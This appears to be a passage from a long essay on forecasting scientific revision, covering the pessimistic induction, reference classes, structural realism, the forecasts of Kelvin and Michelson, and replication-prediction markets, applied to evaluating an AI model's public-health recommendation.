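Even a perfect sample of past theories might mislead a forecaster if science has changed. Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, argues that it has. Over about 300 years, both the number of scientists and the number of journal articles published per year doubled every 15 to 20 years. If the total amount of research doubles every *D* years, the share of it done in the last *t* years is

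1 − 2^(−*t*/*D*).

If the amount of research doubles every 20 years (*D* = 20), about 87% of all research done by the time Fahrbach was writing dates from after 1950, and about 96% from after 1915. He uses the more cautious figures of at least 80% and at least 95%.

Fahrbach argues that the amount of research is a better measure of testing than time is, because more research usually means more chances to find something wrong. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, and all twelve failures belong to the first 5% of scientific work. Fahrbach says the best theories, such as evolution, the periodic table and the germ theory of disease, have been stable through most of the scientific work done so far. He leaves out fundamental physics, which he thinks needs separate treatment.

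He also argues that extrapolating the old failure rate gives an absurd prediction. Between 1600 and 1915, theories of light changed at least four times, while scientists in all fields published about three million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. Scientists now publish more than six million articles a year, so at the same rate there should be a revolution every other month.

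This defeats a forecast that assumes a constant failure rate per article, but few pessimists would make one. A constant rate per year is harder to rule out. The theory of light changed four times in 315 years, or about once every 79 years, and the last change came before the 1930s, roughly 95 years ago. If the old rate still held and changes came at random, the chance of seeing none in 95 years would be *e*^(−95/79), or about 30%. The lack of change in this one field is therefore weak evidence that the rate has fallen. Fahrbach's case depends on many fields having gone without change over the same period.

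In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science* (2018), K. Brad Wray, the best-known critic of this argument, calls it a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege. Past scientists could have argued in much the same way, and they would have been wrong.

Fahrbach's own growth rate supports Wray's point. Under exponential growth, most research is always recent. A successful wave theory of light appeared in the 1820s, so by 1900 physicists had relied on the ether for about 75 years. With a doubling time of 20 years, about 93% of all research up to 1900 was done in that period. A physicist in 1900 could have said that the ether had survived nearly all scientific research to date. Five years later, Einstein published special relativity, which did not need the ether.

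Fahrbach replies in a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, that the physicist of 1900 could have made a similar argument but not the same one, because the evidence then was much weaker. In 2005, for example, two teams confirmed *E* = *mc*² to within 0.00004%, which was 55 times as accurate as the best earlier test. Geologists had mostly accepted plate tectonics by the 1960s, and have since measured the movement of the plates directly with thousands of GPS stations. They wanted to learn details about the plates, but the measurements could have contradicted the theory and didn't. According to Fahrbach, the theories that scientists abandoned had only moderate success, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from them to theories that have passed far more tests, and far harder ones.

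He challenges pessimists to find theories that had this higher level of success in recent decades and were later rejected. He suggests looking in textbooks from the 1960s to the 1980s. He mentions that the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield compared seven astronomy textbooks from four decades and found that they largely agreed on the thermal history of the universe. This is close to the fixed-date test described above, though seven books from one science is a small sample.

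I find Fahrbach convincing about the periodic table.

 

Fahrbach is less helpful to a forecaster who has to judge a theory before knowing whether it will last. The theories on his list are there partly because they have survived, and by his definition a theory with significant false predictions isn't successful. Critics can also ask why today's level of success should guarantee truth, when science might not reach the required level for another century. Fahrbach answers that the large gap between the best theories and the failed ones is a reason to draw the line at today's level. That is reasonable, but it protects only theories well above the line from the pessimistic induction.

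Fahrbach concedes that economics and the other social sciences have collected huge amounts of data without finding very successful theories for large parts of their subjects. In psychology, the new data are spread over many small theories, so none of them gains much support. The foundation's plan depends on how people behave in a pandemic and what governments buy, as well as on germs. The 2036 evaluator will almost certainly not reject the germ theory of disease, but that gives little reason to think it will accept the plan.

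### Ruled-out theories and the ones that remain

Ruhmkorff accuses pessimists of a different statistical error. Predicting the next case from the proportion of past failures works only if the cases are suitably independent, and rival theories of the same thing are not, because at most one of them is true. Similarly, when a detective knows that one of the suspects committed a murder, each suspect's alibi makes the others more likely to be guilty, not less.

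The pessimist's best reply is that the murderer may not be on the list of suspects. Ruhmkorff models this with an urn that holds 99 white balls and one red ball, which represents the true theory. There is a 10% chance that the red ball leaked out before anyone started drawing. Each white ball is a theory that scientists try and reject. Bayes' theorem gives the second column below, and the third follows from it:

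| White balls drawn so far | Chance that the red ball has leaked out | Chance that the next ball is red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| 90 | 0.53 | 0.047 |
| 99 | 0.92 | 0.083 |

Both numbers rise with each failure. After 99 failures, the truth was very likely never in the urn, but the next theory is also about nine times as likely to be true as the first one was. So a long run of failures can be a reason for more confidence in the current theory than in its predecessors, even when that theory is still probably false.

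The outcome depends heavily on the 10%. If the chance of a leak is 0.1% instead, the last ball has about a 91% chance of being red. Ruhmkorff concludes that an optimist need not become a pessimist because of the record, since the two can start with different views on how likely scientists are to think of the true theory. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues separately that scientists often overlook serious alternatives. Real scientists also don't start with a complete list of candidate theories, so it is unclear how they should assign the starting probabilities.

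This objection weakens the simple version of the pessimistic induction but gives little support to optimism. A pessimist needs only one or two equally plausible unknown rivals to show that a present theory is probably false.

### Inductions within one field

Ruhmkorff thinks pessimism has better prospects within a single field. His example is John Ioannidis's 2005 study of 45 medical papers, each of which had more than 1,000 citations and reported early results on some question. One finding, from 1991, was that hormone therapy greatly reduced women's risk of coronary disease. Larger studies in 1998 and 2002 found that it made coronary outcomes worse.

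Nobody had retested 11 of the 45 results. Of the other 34, later and more powerful studies contradicted seven and found that the effect in another seven was less than half as large as first reported. Those 14 results are a failure rate of 41% among the results that were retested.

This induction avoids several of the problems with Laudan's. Published findings are easier to count than theories, and the number of citations gives a rough measure of acceptance. The papers appeared between 1990 and 2003, when methods didn't change much. Ioannidis also offered explanations for the failures, such as small samples and the tendency of journals to publish striking results. Where the same causes are present, we have more reason to expect the same failure rate.

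The failure rate still depends on the 11 untested results. It is 31% if they are all sound and 56% if they are all wrong. The scoring also depends on the order of the studies. If one study finds that a drug lowers cholesterol by 10% and a later one finds 65%, the first counts as confirmed, but if the 65% result comes first, it counts as a failure. Anyone who scores self-forecasts will have to decide whether a verdict of "much better than you thought" counts as a revision.

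Ruhmkorff doesn't think pessimists can combine local inductions like this one to justify a general distrust of science. Early medical findings fail for reasons that don't apply to the germ theory of disease. A pessimist can accept this and reply that the people who most need a forecast are usually relying on early findings. The foundation's estimate of how much clean air reduces transmission could well be such a finding.

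### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a failure rate. The same record can give very different rates, as in this invented example with three fields:

| Field | Accepted theories | Later overturned | Failure rate | Articles published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 16 | 80% | 10,000 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 40% | 90,000 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0% | 900,000 |

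If every theory counts equally, the failure rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. If every field counts equally, the rate is the average of 80%, 40% and 0%, or 40%. If each field counts in proportion to its amount of research, the rate is (0.01 × 80%) + (0.09 × 40%) + (0.9 × 0%), or 4.4%.

All three calculations are correct, but each gives the chance of failure for a theory picked in a different way. In the first, we pick a theory at random. In the second, we pick a field at random and then a theory within it. In the third, we pick an article at random and then a theory from that article's field. Laudan's ratio resembles the first and Fahrbach's weighting by research resembles the third, so a good part of their disagreement is about which calculation to use.

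Someone who knows that a theory belongs to field B should ignore all three and start from B's own rate of 40%. A narrower class is usually more relevant, but its rate is less reliable because it contains fewer theories. B's rate comes from only five, and if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, two failures in five leave a 95% range of about 12% to 78%.

Ioannidis's papers show how much a narrower reference class can change a forecast. Five of the six nonrandomized studies failed, compared with nine of the 39 randomized ones. A forecaster who knew only the overall failure rate would have trusted the first group too much and the second too little.

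The freedom to choose a class also makes it easy to cheat, because someone who already knows which theories failed can usually find a class that excludes them. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposes the class of claims that at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call scientific facts. He says that nobody has ever overturned such a claim. This record is impressive, but large and diverse scientific communities are fairly recent, so many of these claims have had less time to fail than the ether theory had.

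### Error rates of earlier AI models

Suppose the foundation collects 100 strategic recommendations from models released before 2026, and reviewers have since rejected 40 of them. A new model now recommends spending on clean air. The argument between Fahrbach and Wray applies here almost unchanged. The new model's developer can say that it passes tests the old ones failed, and a sceptic can reply that each old model, when it was new, also passed tests its predecessors had failed.

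The foundation can give the 100 old questions to the new model and send its answers to the same reviewers, whereas nobody can ask the physicists of 1850 to try again with better training. If the reviewers reject 25, 25% is a better starting point than 40%. It may be too low, because the new model could have learned from its training data how some of those questions turned out. People also tend to give harder questions to better models, so a model can be better than its predecessors on every old question and still have the same failure rate in use.

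The 100 cases may contain less information than they appear to. Models share many mistakes, so one blind spot could account for a dozen rejections. If *r* is the correlation between any two failures, *n* cases are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *n* = 100 and *r* = 0.1, that is about nine. The margin of error on the 40% grows from about 10 percentage points to about 32. The record is probably also short of slow questions. Reviewers can judge a recommendation about next year's vaccine order sooner than one about the next pandemic, and the failure rates for the two could be quite different.

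A base rate is only a starting point for judging a single conclusion. Suppose 50 of the 100 recommendations each rested on a single study, and reviewers rejected 30 of those and 10 of the other 50. If the clean-air plan rests on a single study of transmission, its chance of revision is nearer 60% than 40%. The foundation should decide which features to look at before it sees which recommendations failed, because if it checks enough features, some will match the failures by chance.

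Any care the new model took in checking this argument is relevant only if carefully checked recommendations fail less often. If the earlier models checked the 40 rejected recommendations just as carefully, the foundation should keep its estimate unchanged.

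## Which conclusions survive, and whether they can be picked out beforehand

In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a pane of glass reflects, assuming that light was a vibration in the ether. Physicists gave up the ether long ago, but they still use his equations. A tally of failed theories, like the one behind Laudan's argument, counts Fresnel's theory as a failure and leaves out the equations that lasted. Likewise, if a later evaluator is going to reject a third of the clean-air plan, the foundation's staff would want to know which parts.

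### What remains of Fresnel's theory

Suppose light hits a glass surface at an angle *i* from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at a smaller angle *r*. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, Fresnel's formula for the height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming wave's height, is

sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*).

For light that vibrates at right angles to that direction, it is

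tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*).

Both formulas leave out plus and minus signs. Squaring the fraction gives the share of energy the glass reflects. When *i* is 60°, *r* is about 35° in ordinary glass. The surface then reflects about 18% of the light that vibrates parallel to it, but only 0.2% of the other kind, which is why polarising sunglasses reduce glare.

Fresnel took the height of a light wave to be the distance that bits of ether move. In Maxwell's later theory it is the strength of an electric field, but both theories give the same formulas.

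The philosopher John Worrall made this example famous in 1989. He used it to defend structural realism, the view that the equations of successful theories tend to be right about how things are related, even when the theories are wrong about what those things are. A forecaster who accepts this view would expect a successful theory's equations to last, but wouldn't count on its account of what the things are.

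Fresnel's case is unusual, because old equations more often survive only as approximations. At the Earth's orbital speed, relativity changes Newton's value for momentum by about five parts in a billion, but at 90% of the speed of light it more than doubles that value. Someone in 1850 who predicted that Newton's equations would survive would have been right about planets and cannonballs, but had no way of knowing that the equations would fail at high speeds. The rule is also of little use for arguments that contain hardly any equations, such as the foundation's ten pages.

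Selective realists trust whichever parts of a theory were responsible for its success, whether or not those parts are equations. In 1993 Philip Kitcher separated the assumptions that scientists use in solving problems from those that merely have to be true for the theory to make sense, and he put the ether in the second group. Stathis Psillos proposed a similar test in 1999, under which a hypothesis deserves trust if scientists needed it to derive a new prediction that turned out to be correct.

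Alai repeats one of Psillos's examples in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*. Pierre-Simon Laplace correctly predicted the speed of sound in air, and his derivation used caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. But the prediction did not depend on caloric. The calculation requires only that air warms up when it is compressed quickly, which physicists still believe.

The foundation's staff could apply the same test. Suppose the model argues that filters remove the tiny droplets that carry viruses, and that in trials, schools with filters had a fifth fewer infections. A plan to put filters in more schools needs the trial result but not the explanation, so it would still hold if filters turned out to work in some other way. If the plan also covers hospitals, where nobody has run a trial, it needs the explanation too, because that is the only reason to expect the same result there.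 So whether an argument needs a particular premise can depend on what the argument is used for.

### Whether anyone could have known

The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that selective realists identify the surviving parts of past theories by looking at today's theories. They see that modern physics has no ether and conclude that Fresnel and Maxwell never needed one. This method guarantees that the parts credited with a theory's success will match the parts that survived. People at the time disagreed about which parts were essential. Maxwell thought that a wave had to have a medium to travel in, so he would have listed the ether among the last things physics could give up.

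Psillos replies that scientists sometimes did identify in advance which conclusions would survive. When Laplace and Antoine Lavoisier published their experiments on heat in 1783, they pointed out that their results held whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can do it, but it doesn't show how often people succeed. To estimate that, a forecaster would need a count that included failures like Maxwell's as well as successes like Laplace's.

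Alai concedes more. Someone who believes that all swans are white will correctly predict the colour of every swan in Urbino, Italy. The belief is false, since Australia has black swans, but the prediction needed only the part that is true. In real science it is practically impossible to say beforehand which part a prediction needed, partly because the answer depends on what else the scientist knew. If later research refutes a hypothesis, we learn that the prediction didn't need all of it. Alai concludes that we hold some completely true beliefs but don't know which ones. That is enough to defend realism, which says only that success is a sign of some truth, but it doesn't help anyone make a where-forecast.

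Even without hindsight, a forecaster can use the fact that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. "European swans are white" is at least as likely to be true as "all swans are white", and Fresnel's equations were always at least as likely to be true as his whole theory. A model ranking its own claims by how likely they are to last can therefore put each claim below the weaker claims that follow from it. But this doesn't rank claims that don't imply one another, and the claims in a plan about air filters, vaccines and prices usually don't. It also favors claims too weak to be useful, such as "some swans are white", which will never need revising.

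### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

Hindsight cannot influence a forecast written down before the outcome is known. Physicists around 1900 made two famous forecasts about their own field, and later writers have misreported both.

In a July 1894 speech at the University of Chicago, as reproduced in The Physics Hypertextbook's *The sixth place of decimals*, Albert Michelson began by warning that it is never safe to rule out marvels greater than those of the past. He then said that physicists had probably firmly established "most of the grand underlying principles", so progress would come mainly from applying them rigorously. He added that an "eminent physicist" had remarked that the future truths of physics were to be looked for in the sixth place of decimals.

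People often leave out the warning and attribute the rest to Lord Kelvin. Montambaux (2026), in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, doubts that Kelvin was the eminent physicist Michelson cited and wonders whether it was Maxwell. If so, Michelson misunderstood him. In 1871, Maxwell described the opinion that physicists would soon have nothing left to do but add decimal places, but he argued against it.

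Michelson was bolder in a 1903 book. He wrote that the chance of new discoveries supplanting the more important laws was "exceedingly remote". He expected precise measurement to turn up exceptions to those laws, which would almost surely lead to further facts and laws without overthrowing the old ones. He had good examples. Lord Rayleigh had found small anomalies in the weight of nitrogen that led to the discovery of a new element, argon. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had studied small irregularities in the motion of Uranus that led to the discovery of Neptune.

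Michelson was right that discoveries would come from small discrepancies, but he underestimated how much they would change. In 1887 he and Edward Morley had searched for an effect of about one part in a hundred million, well beyond the sixth decimal place, and their result became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for relativity. Le Verrier also found an irregularity in Mercury's orbit and again inferred an unseen planet, named Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. The irregularities of Uranus and Mercury were the same sort of evidence, so a forecaster in 1903 could have listed Mercury's orbit as a problem but could not have told whether the explanation would be a new planet or a new theory.

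How badly Michelson's forecast scores depends on what counts as supplanting a law. Engineers still use Newton's laws, and relativity left Maxwell's equations for light unchanged. But if "exceedingly remote" means a 1% chance, and the replacement of Newton's theory of gravity counts as a failure, Michelson's Brier score on that law is 0.98.

### Kelvin's two clouds

Kelvin lectured at the Royal Institution in London on 27 April 1900. In the expanded version, *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (1901), he wrote that two clouds obscured the beauty and clearness of the theory that heat and light are forms of motion.

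One cloud was the problem of how the Earth could move through the ether if the ether was an elastic solid. Kelvin suggested that matter and ether can occupy the same space, which would let the Earth pass through freely. But then ether should be streaming past every laboratory at about 30 kilometres a second, and Michelson and Morley had looked for such a stream and found none. Kelvin could see no flaw in their experiment. He mentioned a "brilliant suggestion" by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz, that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move through the ether, but wrote that he was afraid this cloud was still "very dense".

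The other cloud was Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann's doctrine, now called equipartition, that a molecule's energy divides equally among all the ways it can move. In Montambaux's modern account of the problem, a molecule made of two atoms gets three shares of energy for moving in three directions, two for rotating and two for vibrating. With seven shares, the heat needed to warm a fixed quantity of the gas by one degree should be 7*R*/2, where *R* is a constant. Experimenters measured about 5*R*/2, as if the molecules didn't vibrate. Larger molecules, which have more ways to vibrate, fitted the doctrine even worse.

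In 1905, relativity resolved the ether problem Kelvin had pointed out. Two years later, Einstein used Max Planck's new quantum theory to explain why some vibrations take up no heat. A vibration can gain energy only in steps, and at ordinary temperatures the steps are often too large. Kelvin had therefore correctly forecast two places where physics needed revision.

Kelvin's ideas about the replacements were much worse. He kept the ether, and he thought the fault in equipartition lay in the reasoning behind it. To show this, his secretary William Anderson worked through more than five thousand impacts of imaginary particles by hand, drawing some of the speeds from shuffled cards. In one run of 300 collisions, the squared speeds of one atom added up to 2.4 times those of another, when equipartition required the totals to be equal. Kelvin ended by suggesting that the simplest way out was to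 deny equipartition. He was partly right, since equipartition does fail for real gases, but it fails because the classical laws of motion fail, and he was still using those laws to calculate the impacts.

Rayleigh located the problem more accurately, but he didn't recognise quantum theory as the solution. In January 1900, in a passage that Kelvin quotes, he wrote that the difficulty concerned "general dynamics" and not just the theory of gases. When physicists met in Brussels in 1911 to discuss the quantum theory, he sent a letter saying he found it hard to regard the theory as an accurate picture of reality. Montambaux notes that he didn't mention Einstein's solution, which had been in print for four years.

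Most readers know an inaccurate version of Kelvin's lecture. In *Kelvin's clouds*, Passon (2021) found errors in all 13 of the textbooks and popular works he identified that cite it. Twelve claim that one of the clouds was black-body radiation, the light that a hot object gives off, which Kelvin never mentioned. He never called the clouds small either. Passon also reports that the remark "There is nothing new to be discovered in physics now" appears nowhere in Kelvin's writings. Vickers, who defends science against sceptics, includes it as an example of the quotations they use, but says only that Kelvin "reportedly" made it. These errors make Kelvin look complacent when he was a good forecaster, and anyone who compiled a track record of forecasts from the textbooks would get it badly wrong.

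The true story probably makes physicists look better at locating future revisions than they were, because people remember Kelvin's clouds for having turned out to matter. To find out how good they were, we would need a list of every problem they considered serious in 1900, including those solved the next year without any change to accepted theory. Kelvin was also unusual among physicists. According to Passon, others saw him by then as the last prominent believer in a purely mechanical world, so his clouds were problems for a view that many of them were already abandoning.

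But the trouble with heat was public long before Einstein solved it in 1907. In 1875 Maxwell called it the greatest difficulty yet for the molecular theory. Listing the results that don't fit is much easier than explaining them, and the foundation could ask its model for such a list today. If schools in one country saw no benefit from filters and nobody knows why, that unexplained result is a better place to expect a revision than a premise in which the model merely reports low confidence.

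### The 95 per cent rule

Vickers tries to identify lasting claims beforehand with two conditions, 95% agreement among scientists and a scientific community that is large, international and diverse in perspective. The scientists must also be willing to state the claim without hedging. His examples of what we know include the facts that the Sun is a star and that smoking causes cancer.

The rule relies on scientists' opinions because nobody can personally check all the evidence for such a claim. Vickers supports it with cases in which scientists agreed on something before they had instruments that could show it. For example, chemists agreed that the benzene molecule was a hexagonal ring, and microscopes later confirmed it. He reports that a solid consensus has passed this kind of test every time.

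Geology offers a possible counterexample. For much of the 20th century, most geologists rejected continental drift and believed that the continents had never moved. *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2024), a review by Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education, discusses the case. Vickers answers that the belief in fixed continents met neither condition. There were prominent dissenters, such as Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain. But nobody polled the world's geologists in 1930, so a historian who already knows that the continents move has to decide whether the dissenters made up 4% of the field, which would make the case a counterexample, or 6%, which would not. Stanford's objection about theories therefore applies to opinions too.

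Classical physics is a harder case, and Vickers handles it less well. He argues that 19th-century physicists were not a diverse community because about 99% of them were men, and admits that this may look like a "cheap" escape. Branch agrees that it does. The condition is about perspectives, a term Vickers never defines, and he would have to show that a community of men lacked diverse ones. Branch adds that the rule gets less interesting the stricter Vickers makes it.

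Vickers could have given the better answer that much of what textbooks now call classical physics was never a consensus. Passon's account of Kelvin shows that physicists in 1900 disagreed about equipartition and about whether mechanics was fundamental. But that answer doesn't cover assumptions that hardly anyone discussed. Nearly every physicist in 1900 assumed that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone, but according to relativity, they may not be. A survey would probably not have asked about this because the answer would have seemed too obvious.

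Dated surveys would at least remove the hindsight. Vickers has founded an Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus, which aims to poll scientists around the world repeatedly. But the answers will depend on how scientists use words. Branch gives the example of Jerry Coyne and Kevin Padian, who are equally keen defenders of evolution. Coyne called a book *Why Evolution Is True*, and Padian worried at length about the word "true" in his review of it. Vickers also acknowledges that scientists might start using "fact" differently if they knew what depended on it.

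Alai asks why such agreement should be reliable at all. Vickers answers that science rewards people for finding faults, so a claim that hardly anyone disputes must have enormous evidence behind it. But he grants that scientists may also adopt a view because others hold it, and in the end he relies on the historical record. He lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met his standard long ago. Even if they were a random and independent sample, 30 successes without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence.

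Alai tries to supply the missing reason, but his argument doesn't work as it stands. The astronomers who predicted Neptune were right to within one degree in either direction, a range of two degrees out of 360, so a false theory would do that well by luck about once in 180 times. Alai infers that there is a 1 in 180 chance that they used false hypotheses. But that figure is the chance that a false theory succeeds, which can be very different from the chance that a successful theory is false. Suppose only one in a hundred such theories is true. Out of 10,000 theories, the 100 true ones would all make the right prediction, and so would about 55 of the 9,900 false ones. A theory that passed the test would then have about a 65% chance of being true, rather than the 99% that Alai's inference implies.

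Alai anticipates part of this objection, replying that scientists don't choose theories at random but have methods that often lead them to true ones. Even if they do, the argument then depends on how good those methods are, which the pessimist disputes. Le Verrier, for example, correctly predicted Neptune using the same theory of gravity that led him to predict Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

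Alai's conclusion is more modest than Vickers's. He suspects that people can widely agree on claims that are far from completely true, and thinks the rule shows only that some part of a claim will last, possibly a part nobody can identify. This seems too cautious for basic claims such as "the Sun is a star", but it is about right for a large theory, where we again face the problem of identifying which part will last.

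The foundation will rarely be able to use the rule, because few claims reach 95% agreement and those that fall short may still be true. Branch reports that Vickers doesn't yet count even the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as meeting that threshold, and the clean-air plan is much further from it. The foundation also couldn't poll 100 language models instead of scientists, because models share too many mistakes to count as a diverse community.

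### Which studies will replicate

The plan's estimate of how much clean air reduces transmission may rest on one or two recent studies, and few people outside the field will have an opinion on them. But a study can be tested quickly by repeating it with new data, which is called a replication. Researchers have tested many times whether people or machines can forecast how replications will turn out.

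The largest effort was SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), its researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018. For 49% of the papers, they found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. On average, the new effects were less than half as large as the original ones. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a paper from those fields should start with a probability of about one half that its findings will replicate.

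People who read the papers can do better than that. SCORE collected human forecasts in two ways, with prediction markets and with structured group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the two methods on 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of the outcomes correctly and the groups 68%. When a study that replicated was paired with one that didn't, each method gave the replicated study the higher forecast about 76% of the time (this measure is called the AUC, and guessing would score 50%). With only 37 studies, the margin of error on the markets' 73% is about 14 points.

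Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, asked participants to estimate the chance that well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Participants then got $50 each to trade on the outcomes. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, and the survey's correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An analysis that pooled earlier projects found higher correlations, 0.58 for markets and 0.56 for surveys.

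The forecasters were too optimistic nearly every time. In the pooled projects, markets overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points and surveys by 12. Chandrashekar and colleagues found the same bias: the market forecast was 70% and the survey forecast 65%, but only 57% of the experiments replicated. These forecasters had no stake in the original findings, so a researcher or a model forecasting the fate of its own conclusion might well be even more optimistic. Once the bias has been measured, it is easy to correct by lowering every forecast by the usual amount.

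The published numbers may already contain much of what the experts know. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) tests a purely statistical forecast called predictive power and recommends it as a cheap alternative to prediction markets. By a rough calculation, a result that just reaches significance, with a *p*-value of 0.05, has about an even chance of reaching it again in a replication of the same size, if nothing else is known about the effect. For a *p*-value of 0.001, the chance is about 83%. The real chances are lower because journals prefer striking results, but ranking results this way is still useful. The foundation's staff could do this calculation for the transmission studies in an afternoon.

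Machines did badly at first. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that the three automated systems in SCORE could not separate the findings that replicated from those that didn't. The systems were designed to predict human experts' judgements of a claim, and they did so modestly well. This is a reason to be cautious about using a forecast of a verdict as a guide to the truth.

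*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025), which used the following generation of tools, had language models play the participants in 14 experiments and checked whether the original effect appeared. Nine of the 14 had replicated with people. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached 77% on the F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives it found. How good that is depends on what counts as a positive. If it is a successful replication, answering "yes" all 14 times would score 78%, but if it is a failed one, answering "no" all 14 times would score only 53%. Either way, 14 studies are too few to settle much.

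The best recent evidence comes from a public competition that the Center for Open Science began in 2025. Teams used automated methods of any kind to estimate each claim's probability of replicating, so the results don't test language models specifically. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* report figures for each team's best entry. A team that answered 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25.

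| Round | Claims | Replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the claims that teams rated highest and lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% and 29% |

(The last column compares the top fifth of the ratings with the bottom fifth.)

Before the second round, the organisers gave teams the outcomes of the first to learn from. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and that the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. The median is still below the 0.76 that SCORE's human forecasters reached on a smaller set of studies. The Center for Open Science wants models to achieve Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies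 on them to evaluate research.

The third round's claims came from research on health behaviour, which is closer to the foundation's subject. The models still separated better claims from worse ones, but their probabilities were too high, especially in their most confident predictions. The Center for Open Science suspects that teams had got used to the replication rates of the earlier rounds, though it cautions that 41 claims is a small sample. A team that made this mistake by giving every claim the second round's rate of 55%, when the true rate was 46%, would have scored about 0.257, slightly worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

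## Predicting ideas nobody has had

Forecasters who bet on replications know both possible outcomes in advance. But the evaluator of 2036 might reject the clean-air plan in favour of something nobody had thought of in 2026. Kelvin identified two real problems in his 1900 lecture, but he couldn't have listed quantum theory as a solution because it didn't exist yet.

### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

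The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can foresee such ideas. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he was attacking the belief, which he associated with Marx among others, that social science can work out where history is going. His argument runs:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
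3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to deny after the steam engine and the atomic bomb. Popper defended the second by pointing out that people can't anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow, because then they would already know it today. He meant this to cover machines too. A calculating machine predicting its own future result has to work out that result first, so its prediction comes too late.

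This defence works against predictions made with certainty, but much less well against probabilistic ones. Anyone who knows today that scientists will learn tomorrow that a hypothesis is true already knows that it is true. But someone who gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.7 can forecast that tomorrow's experiment will probably support it, without knowing that it is true. For hypotheses that somebody has already stated, Popper's point adds little to the martingale property. His point about machines has a similar gap, since a machine can often guess its own result by a shortcut, as Eternis-Forecaster often did when it had to answer without reasoning.

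Alasdair MacIntyre, who credits Popper with the argument, applies it in *After Virtue* (1981) to ideas that nobody has stated. In his example, two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When the other asks what a wheel is, the first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. He then realises that he has invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it in the future.

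MacIntyre argues that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it. He concludes that radically new concepts can't be predicted, but he doesn't extend this to other inventions. An engineer can predict a bridge longer than any that exists, because she already knows what a longer bridge would be.

The second premise is sound, at least for wheels. The first is too strong, because people can identify an invention by what it will do. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that within ten years someone would find a way to move a certain boulder without dragging it. If someone had then invented the wheel, the forecaster would have been right without inventing anything. A physicist in 1900 could have predicted that by 1910 there would be an accepted explanation of why gases take up less heat than equipartition requires. That forecast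 is less informative than one that states the explanation, but it is much more informative than "something will change", and a judge could score it.

Forecasters can also predict inventions without describing them. A patent office can plan next year's staffing from the number of applications in earlier years, without knowing what any of the new inventions will be. The foundation's model did something similar when it assigned 15% to "anything else".

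### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives reasons to think that such a number should often be much higher, at least for theories about things nobody can observe directly. Scientists often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have considered the true theory. According to Stanford, scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they had and failed to think of an alternative that the evidence of the time also supported well and that later scientists came to accept.

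Stanford's main cases come from 19th-century work on heredity. In 1868 Darwin suggested that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and help build the same part in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never grasped another possibility, that parent and child are alike because the same hereditary material produced them both. Francis Galton and August Weismann did think of that, but Weismann believed that cells come to differ because each gets a different portion of the material as the embryo develops. He missed the idea, now accepted by biologists, that nearly every cell keeps the full set and different cells use different parts of it.

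Laudan's induction is about theories, whereas Stanford's is about the people who come up with them. A theory can pass many tests and still be only the best of those people have thought of so far. In Ruhmkorff's urn analogy, the red ball may have leaked out before anyone started drawing, and Stanford's cases are evidence that such leaks are common.

Michael Devitt and others have replied that science has got better at searching, with more scientists, better instruments and better methods. Stanford answered in 2015 that modern institutions may have made science more conservative. Research now depends on grants, and the reviewers who award them tend to prefer projects that fit accepted theory.

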